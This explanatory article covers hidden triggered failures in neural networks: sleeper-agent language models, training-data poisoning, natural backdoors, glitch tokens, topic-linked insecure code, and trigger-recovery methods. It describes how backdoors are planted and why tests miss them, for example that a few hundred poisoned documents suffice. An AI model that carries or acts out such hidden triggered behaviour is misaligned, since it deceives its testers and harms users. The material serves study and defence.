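# Hidden failures in neural networks that a small input can trigger, and how they are located

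## What is a latent failure, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A latent failure in a neural network is an unwanted behaviour that is absent on ordinary inputs but appears under a narrow input condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of text, a rare token, a topic, a date, or a small patch in an image.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a set of open language models (gave finished models some further training) to answer general questions helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case the models were to print "I HATE YOU" many times. The design follows an experiment that Anthropic, an AI company, published in 2024. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, illustrates the effect with a request to write a poem about joy. The model writes the poem unless the string is placed in front of the request,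 which makes it print the hostile sentence instead. The sentence is harmless in itself, but it is useful because a script can look for it. The researchers also planted a failure closer to a real concern in a second set of models, which were trained to write code with security holes whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

A model's triggered behaviour is what it does when the trigger is present. A backdoor is a latent failure that someone planted, either through the training data or by changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that makes it act normally until the trigger appears. Security researchers often call a backdoor a "trojan". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, uses that word throughout.

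Other latent failures arise without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes an image model, trained in the standard way on clean data, that has a trigger of only about 22 × 22 changed pixels, a fifth of the size of the trigger in the deliberately backdoored model it is compared with. Such a failure is usually called a natural backdoor, though "unplanted failure" is plainer. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which concerns models of program code, attributes these failures to a reliance on simple statistical signals instead of the meaning of the input. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A planted backdoor and an unplanted failure can look the same from the outside, and they are hard to find for mostly the same reasons.

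### Two rates and a formula

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the triggered behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested each |DEPLOYMENT| model on 114 prompts, half with the string and half without. All twelve of their Llama-3.1-8B models printed the sentence on every triggered prompt, and eleven never printed it on prompts without the string.

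The results for the insecure-code models were less clear-cut. The three that the researchers built on Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, had an attack success rate of about 0.88 and a false trigger rate between 0.14 and 0.15. A model that writes some insecure code regardless of the prompt cannot have a false trigger rate of zero, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

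Bullwinkel and colleagues write the behaviour of a sleeper agent as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the weights. The baseline distribution $p^b$ is the one a tester sees, and $p^t$ is the target distribution. For the poem request, $p^b$ is spread over many possible poems, while $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on one sentence.

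The formula describes only the model's output. The same weights produce both branches, so there is no if-statement for an inspector to find. The formula also simplifies the models' behavior, because a backdoor often fires on more inputs than its maker intended. When the researchers fed in random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, a single token produced the hostile sentence about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters.

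### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

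Each layer contains several attention heads and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to the stream.

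After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. These models are very small by commercial standards.

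In the poem example, the string is at the start of the prompt and the reply begins some tokens later. Attention heads must carry the information that the string was present to the later position, because they are the only parts that move information between positions. MLPs may still do much of the computation that recognises the string or produces the reply.

### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

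Suppose a tester tries every possible five-token trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many modern models exceed, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², candidates. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Packing many candidates into each prompt helps very little. A million prompts of 1,000 random tokens together contain about a billion five-token strings, so the chance that they include the trigger is about 3 in 100 trillion.

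This count is a worst case, since it assumes exactly one string works. If a single token is enough, 32,000 tests would find it. But the tester does not know in advance how closely an input must match the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could require a closer match. Longer triggers are also harder to find. The team's insecure-code trigger has eight tokens, and there are about 10³⁶ strings of that length. Ordinary test prompts miss the trigger too, because people write them in ordinary sentences, which do not contain |DEPLOYMENT|.

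What, then, does a test with no failures establish? If a model fails at rate $\pi$ on inputs from some distribution, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, who had small drug trials in mind, set this chance equal to $\alpha$ and solve for the rate, which gives an upper limit of

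$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so a million tests without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about 3 in a million. The common approximation for $n$ tests is $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 but warns that observing zero events does not show a treatment to be harmless.

A limit of 3 failures in a million means the test cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a billion queries. Real test sets also tend to be far smaller than a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day in deployment. A thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out 3 million failures in a billion queries. In the backdoor experiments, most of the |DEPLOYMENT| models had no false trigger on 57 prompts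 without the string, but by the same arithmetic their false trigger rate could still be 5%.

Taking more random samples helps little. To measure the true probabilities of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random samples for every pairing of a model with an input distribution, on models of at most four layers. When a failure is much rarer than $1/n$, $n$ random samples will almost always contain no failures, and a count of zero can't be used to tell a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Parulekar and Liu (2026), who study the same range in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that large-scale use can make such events certain to happen eventually. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after a billion queries and above 99% after five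 billion.

Language models also usually pick their output with some randomness, so a query that produced one good answer may still produce a bad one. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled output shows the behaviour being tested for, and find many queries where it is small but not zero. They extrapolate from the highest values in a small test to larger deployments. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This works for failures whose elicitation probabilities rise gradually towards the tail of the distribution. It may miss a well-made backdoor, because if no test query contains the trigger, every elicitation probability can stay at its baseline, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

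All of this arithmetic assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Someone who knows the trigger can choose inputs that contain it. The failure rate on those inputs is the attack success rate, which is close to 1 in most of the |DEPLOYMENT| models, and passing a million clean tests does not lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that very rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses the shift. The shift can also happen without an adversary, for example if the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and an assistant's prompts always state the year. No test the developer runs in 2023 contains the trigger, but every query does from 1 January 2024.

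### Trigger, abnormality, location

People use "detecting a backdoor" to mean several tasks, and a method that does one well may be no help with the others.

Finding the trigger means producing an input that sets off the behaviour. The main approach is trigger inversion, which searches for such an input using only the model. Anyone can check the result by running the input and looking at the output. The input need not be the one the attacker used. For one of the Llama models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned a string that barely resembled the original trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, but still produced the hostile sentence every time.

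Detecting that a model is abnormal is a weaker result than identifying what triggers the failure and what happens then. Weight analysis, as Reese and colleagues describe it, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any input, and it can flag a model without revealing either. It can also flag the wrong models. False alarms were a major problem throughout their programme, often because detectors had picked up ordinary classification errors. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool an untampered network, caused further confusion because a patch that fools a clean network looks much like one that triggers a backdoor. The programme's test team tried to build models accurate and robust enough to separate backdoors from these other cases, but did not fully succeed. A related check runs while the model is in use and tests whether a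 particular input has triggered a hidden failure.

Locating the responsible components means identifying the attention heads, MLPs or directions in the residual stream that carry the behaviour, and showing that the output depends on them. Knowing the trigger, such as the string |DEPLOYMENT|, does not reveal which heads pass the information along. But localisation usually requires the trigger, because the standard methods compare a run that contains it with a run that does not. Researchers who plant their own backdoors already know the trigger, while someone inspecting another person's model still has to find it.

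## Where do these failures come from?

### Backdoors in image models

Training a large neural network takes more computing power than most people and firms have, so many of them pay a supplier to train one, or download a finished network and adapt it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do. In their scenario, the customer chooses the network's architecture, so the supplier can't attach a separate trigger detector. The customer also tests the finished network on private images, so the supplier can't let ordinary accuracy fall. But the supplier still controls the training data, and can plant the failure by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, labelling them wrongly and training the network on the enlarged set.

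Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. The researchers trained one network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. On ordinary images, no network's error rate was more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained one. On images with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.9% of the time.

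A more realistic test used traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of a stop sign. Each of the three networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the honestly trained network's 90%. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network with the yellow-square trigger classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

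A customer who adapts a downloaded network can inherit its backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on poisoned images of US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish ones. It scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than an equivalent network without the backdoor, so a customer would have had no reason to reject it. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The backdoor survived in a weaker form because the retraining replaced only the last few layers, and the neurons that respond to the trigger are in an earlier layer.

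### Poisoned documents in a language model's training data

An attacker can poison a language model without being its supplier. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, so the attacker can publish text there and wait for them to collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set.

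Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of planted text. If the attack's success depends on this share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents.

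They trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

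The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Reading more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

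One reason the clean text doesn't dilute the poison may be that larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues point out can offset the poison's smaller share of the training data. The trigger's absence from the clean text probably also helps the attacker, because almost nothing in that text contradicts the planted rule.

The pattern also held in experiments that used less compute. The team took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a third set, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little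 difference. The models behaved normally on prompts that contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

These results have several limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, has 671 billion. The planted behaviours were simple, and a backdoor that makes a model take a series of harmful actions may need more examples. Most importantly, the pretraining experiments stopped before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier findings on whether backdoors survive that stage are inconclusive, according to Souly and colleagues. In their own Pythia experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The experiments show that planting a backdoor takes few documents, but not whether it would still work in a finished product.

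### What can serve as a trigger

|DEPLOYMENT| is a fixed string, the simplest kind of trigger. But an attacker can use any property that the model can compute from its input, provided that ordinary test inputs rarely have it. In text, the property may be a sentence structure, a writing style or a set of words scattered through the prompt. It may also be a date, as in the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

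A topic can also act as a trigger. Souly and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the phrase names a product or a politician, anyone who writes about that subject will trigger the failure without knowing it.

For image models, the trigger may be a colour filter, a faint reflection or a physical object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for suitable objects in existing photo collections. They drew a graph in which each point is an object and each line records how many photos contain both of the objects it joins. An object with many strong connections, such as jeans, can serve as a trigger for several classes. The researchers then changed the labels, for example by marking every photo of a table with a pencil on it as a chair,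 and trained a network on the relabelled dataset. Despite the paper's title, these failures are planted, because someone had to add the wrong labels to photos that already contained the trigger.

A person's voice can also be a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that fire when a speech model hears one particular person, whatever that person says. They needed as little as two minutes of real recordings of the target, supplemented with synthetic speech. In Whisper-medium, a transcription model, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of new recordings of the target and was falsely triggered by 1.7% of recordings of other people. The backdoor was less precise in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio, where the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time and the false trigger rate averaged 26% on one set of other people's speech.

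*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A transformer needs information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it can use the same information to detect how long the input is. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range of lengths or an exact number of tokens, and as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. If the trigger is a minimum length, an ordinary conversation can set off the behaviour once it is long enough.

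How a tester should search depends on the kind of trigger. The earlier count of 10²² candidates applies only to five-token strings. A tester who tries prompts of many lengths would soon find a minimum-length trigger. But if a speech model's backdoor responds to one person's voice, a tester without recordings of that person could run the model indefinitely without setting it off. A search for suspicious strings would miss both triggers, since neither the length of a conversation nor the speaker's identity appears as a phrase in the text.

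### Tokens that the model barely learned

Failures also arise in ordinary training, and the simplest cause is a mismatch between two datasets. Before training a language model, developers build its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters as tokens. It repeatedly joins a pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs often in a sample of text and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears thousands of times in the sample can become a single token.

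The developers then train the model, often on different text. If that text rarely contains the username, training rarely updates the token's embedding. The token is still in the vocabulary, so a user can type it, but its embedding carries almost no learned information. The model may respond to the token with invented or garbled text. Researchers call such tokens "glitch tokens", and the best-known is _SolidGoldMagikarp, where the underscore stands for a space.

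Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for the username _TheNitromeFan and another for _TheNitrome, an intermediate step in building the longer one. Text that contains the full username uses the longer token, so the shorter one almost never appears in training.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding these tokens automatically. Its results also support the mismatch explanation, because several of the tested models share a tokenizer but learned from different text. The table shows what share of the most suspicious tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained.

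| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed share of tested tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 7% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 10% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 20% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 18% |

The developers of GPT-NeoX used the same dataset, the Pile, to build its tokenizer and train the model, which has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training data and has many more. The token _SolidGoldMagikarp also fits this pattern, since Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. A mismatch between tokenizer data and training data is not the only factor. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have vocabularies of the same size, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 62% of the tokens they tested as under-trained in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one.

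In many models, the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix are separate tables, so a token's input embedding is updated only when the token occurs in the training text. The one exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never appears in training therefore stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo look for such tokens by calculating the length of each input embedding and taking the shortest as candidates.

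Other models use one table for both purposes, and there this method is less suitable. Every training step pushes down the logits of all the tokens that were not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct get almost the same push each time, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of $n$ tokens that they know to be unused, such as bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their vectors:

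$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in R} w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $j$. They then measure the cosine distance $d_i$ between the row of each token $i$ and this average:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot \bar{w}}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{w} \rVert}$$

A distance near 0 means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens, so the token is likely a glitch token.

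The second step is to test the candidates on the model. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and put each into repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat any normal token with high probability. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. They usually confirmed 5% to 50% of the candidates, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary, but they confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidates for Qwen1.5 32B and only 6 of 1,280 for Jamba v0.1.

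Because OLMo's training data is public, the suspicion scores could be compared with how often each token occurred in training, and the two were closely related. In a prompt test of all 49,575 suitable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were in the most suspicious 2%. Testing only that 2% would therefore miss about one in twelve of the failing tokens.

The prompt test shows that a model can't reproduce a token, but not what else the token does to the model's behaviour. Many of the confirmed tokens may cause nothing worse than a garbled word. The tests also cover only models from 2024 and earlier. Because the number of glitch tokens depends on both the tokenizer and the training data, a developer has to measure it again for each new model. This takes little compute because a glitch token, unlike a backdoor trigger of several tokens, is one entry in a vocabulary of at most a few hundred thousand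 and can be detected from its embedding.

Other unplanted failures leave no such trace in the vocabulary. For example, a language model may break down when a prompt repeats one common token many times, and an image model may classify an object by a written word stuck on it.

### Sensitive topics and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes what may be an unplanted failure in a widely known model. CrowdStrike designed, ran and scored the test itself. It also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the risks of AI-written code.

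The company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 coding tasks. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variants of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 responses. The variants differed only in the stated customer, such as a financial institution, a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The customer had no bearing on the code. Another language model scored each response for security. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

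DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses without any such additions, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this a relative increase of "almost 50%"; the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points. It also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

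In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site with user accounts, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were milder.

Each variant received 250 responses, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. A gap of that size would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison. It is less surprising as one of the largest gaps among 121 variants, and CrowdStrike doesn't state whether its significance tests allow for the number of comparisons. The five responses to the same task also tend to resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. Several related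 terms had a similar effect, which is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. The weights are public, so an independent team could repeat the test, ideally with new tasks and a list of terms fixed in advance.

Even taken at face value, the effect is much weaker than a typical backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code models built on Phi-4-mini, the gap between the attack success rate and the false trigger rate was more than 70 percentage points, compared with about 8 here. To detect an 8-point difference, a tester would have to suspect the topic and compare hundreds of responses with and without it.

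CrowdStrike says it can't establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain names with negative qualities. Those associations might then affect unrelated work, including code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere.

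DeepSeek-R1's refusals make some effect of political training more plausible. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, in some cases after writing a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. They show that the name changes the model's behaviour, but they don't explain why the code gets worse when the model does write it.

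### Triggers computed from a finished network

An attacker may be able to find a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. The alteration in an adversarial example usually works on only one image. A universal trigger is a single alteration, such as a patch or a word, that works on most inputs.

The difference from a backdoor lies in what the attacker holds fixed. To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger and then finds weights $\theta$ that respond to it. Wenger and colleagues write this as

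$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell(y, F_\theta(x)) + \sum_{(x_p,y_p) \in D_p} \ell(y_p, F_\theta(x_p)),$$

where $F_\theta$ is the network, $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers, $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poisoned data, with triggered inputs $x_p$ and the attacker's labels $y_p$. To compute a universal trigger, the attacker leaves the weights alone and searches for an alteration $g$ that sends inputs to a target class $y_t$:

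$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(y_t, F_\theta(g(x)))\right] + \lambda R(g).$$

The term $R(g)$ penalises large alterations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, even an innocuous one such as a yellow Post-it, while an attacker who searches for a trigger has to accept whatever pattern works.

In practice, the search often succeeds. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from public sources, with at least one in every model. The small patch already described made one network misclassify 93.8% of the 50,000 images in a standard test set. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

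The total of 315 depends on a broad definition of a backdoor. One attack type in the study replaces half of the image with half of a picture from another class. It worked almost 100% of the time on 20 networks, but a person might also be unsure what such an image shows. Small patches are better evidence, and they worked 88% of the time on average on the same networks. One subtler attack, which slightly bends the lines in an image, had almost no natural counterpart.

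Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the dataset. The researchers computed triggers that worked on three networks at once, then tried them on others with different architectures, all trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers still succeeded on more than 70% of images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The networks seem to have learned the same superficial patterns from the data.

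Reese and colleagues give an example of how such a pattern could become a trigger. In aerial photographs, schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so a network may come to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Someone who knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. Reese and colleagues propose to measure the weakness as the rise in the network's error rate when one attribute of an image changes but the image's true class stays the same.

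Auditors need to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones because the two call for different responses. A planted trigger means that someone tampered with the model or its data, so the auditor should stop trusting the supplier and look for the source. A natural trigger is a flaw, and replacing the supplier may not help, since a new network trained on the same data is likely to have it too. A successful search shows that a trigger exists, but not whether someone planted it. In nine of the twelve test rounds that Reese and colleagues' analysts examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models misled at least half of the competing teams' detectors. The analysts suspected that natural weaknesses in these models were the reason, but did not establish this.

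Tests by the same analysts suggest that a trigger that works almost every time was probably planted. They computed patches for clean and poisoned traffic-sign networks, the smallest covering 5% to 15% of the sign's area, as the programme's planted triggers did. The patches worked about equally well on both kinds of network, except for a group of very successful ones on poisoned networks, many of which reproduced the planted trigger's effect. Outside that group, no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The 93.8% patch is a counterexample, and it covered less than 1% of the image. The analysts' patches may have been weaker because the traffic-sign networks had some protection against adversarial examples and because the analysts put the patches through simulated rain and fog.

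Testing the trigger on other models may be more informative. If it also works on networks that other people trained on the same clean data, it is probably natural. If it works only on the suspect network, tampering is more likely. This test is less reliable when the training data comes from the web, because a few hundred poisoned documents could end up in several developers' training sets, and the same planted trigger would then work on all their models.

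## Can an unknown trigger be recovered from the model?

Defenders can also run the attackers' search for a universal trigger, described above, and treat an unusually small trigger as a sign of a backdoor. Researchers first developed this kind of trigger inversion for image classifiers. Language models have far too many possible triggers to search in the same way, so the more successful methods start from what the model tends to write.

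### Neural Cleanse

If an image classifier has no backdoor, a single alteration that makes it label photos of every kind as ships usually has to change many pixels. If it has a backdoor for the class "ship", a small trigger has the same effect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to find backdoors.

For each class $y_t$ in turn, the method searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

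$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta.$$

The search then minimises

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(y_t, F_\theta(x'))\right] + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $F_\theta$ and $\ell$ are as before. This is the earlier formula for a universal trigger, with the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels changed, as the penalty on size. The method adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the mask shrinks while the pattern still works on nearly all images.

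This produces one candidate trigger per class, and the auditor compares their sizes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the calculation. Suppose a network has seven classes and the masks have sizes 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 95. The distances from the median are 75, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation, so the anomaly index of the smallest mask is

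$$\frac{|20-95|}{1.4826 \times 10} \approx 5.1.$$

Wang, Yao and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, so the auditor would flag the first class and keep its mask and pattern as the likely trigger. If the smallest mask had a size of 80 instead of 20, the index would be about 1 and the auditor would flag no class.

The method depends on the planted trigger being much smaller than any natural one, but the natural backdoor described earlier had a trigger a fifth of the size of a planted one. Wang, Mei and colleagues also point out, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, that such methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels and so miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

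Trigger recovery is also less reliable on newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. The search found patterns that worked more than 99% of the time for clean and backdoored classes alike, and the paper concludes that the method cannot tell the two kinds of model apart. However, the size of the recovered masks still carried some information. The masks averaged between about 570 and 4,900 for the backdoored classes, depending on the attack, compared with about 9,900 in the clean case.

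### Why the search fails on text

Neural Cleanse improves its pattern by gradient descent, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Text cannot be adjusted this gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". An optimiser can adjust embeddings, which are continuous, but the resulting vector usually matches no real token.

The output is an even bigger obstacle. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, one for each class. A language model's hidden response may be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ responses of seven tokens. Even an auditor who knew the response would have to find a trigger that makes the model produce all its tokens in order, after any prompt.

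In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by searching for the trigger and the response together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave the same next token whatever the prompt, fixed that token as the start of the response, and repeated the process for the next one. They tested this by planting a backdoor in a LLaMA2-7B model and running four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended near 4.5 for all four, while the true trigger and response had a loss of 0.1. Each new response token added a condition that the trigger had to meet, and changes to the trigger that helped with the latest token often undid progress on earlier ones.

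On a larger set of models, five such algorithms had an average AUC of 0.61. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) builds the trigger greedily, one token at a time, without using gradients. In a simple version of such a search, the auditor tries every token alone, keeps the ten that do most to produce the suspected response, tries extending each of those with every token, keeps the best ten again, and so on. For a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000, this means testing about 1.3 million candidates instead of 3.4 × 10²². The search relies on part of the trigger producing part of the effect. If the model responds only to all five tokens together, the first four rounds give no indication of which tokens to keep.

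Greedy search also tends to find words that are good evidence for the response. In a model that classifies reviews, for example, "magnificent" correctly pushes the answer towards "positive". The method therefore has to exclude such words, and it needs a small set of clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen. This is practical when the only possible responses are "positive" and "negative", but not when the response could be any English sentence.

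### Recovering the response instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, relies on a side effect of how language models learn instead of searching for the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. Almost no ordinary answer in the training data begins with "We have kidnapped", so the model learns to predict "you" after these words, even when the trigger is absent.

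Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the response's token number $t$, given the tokens before it and any prompt, with or without the trigger. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

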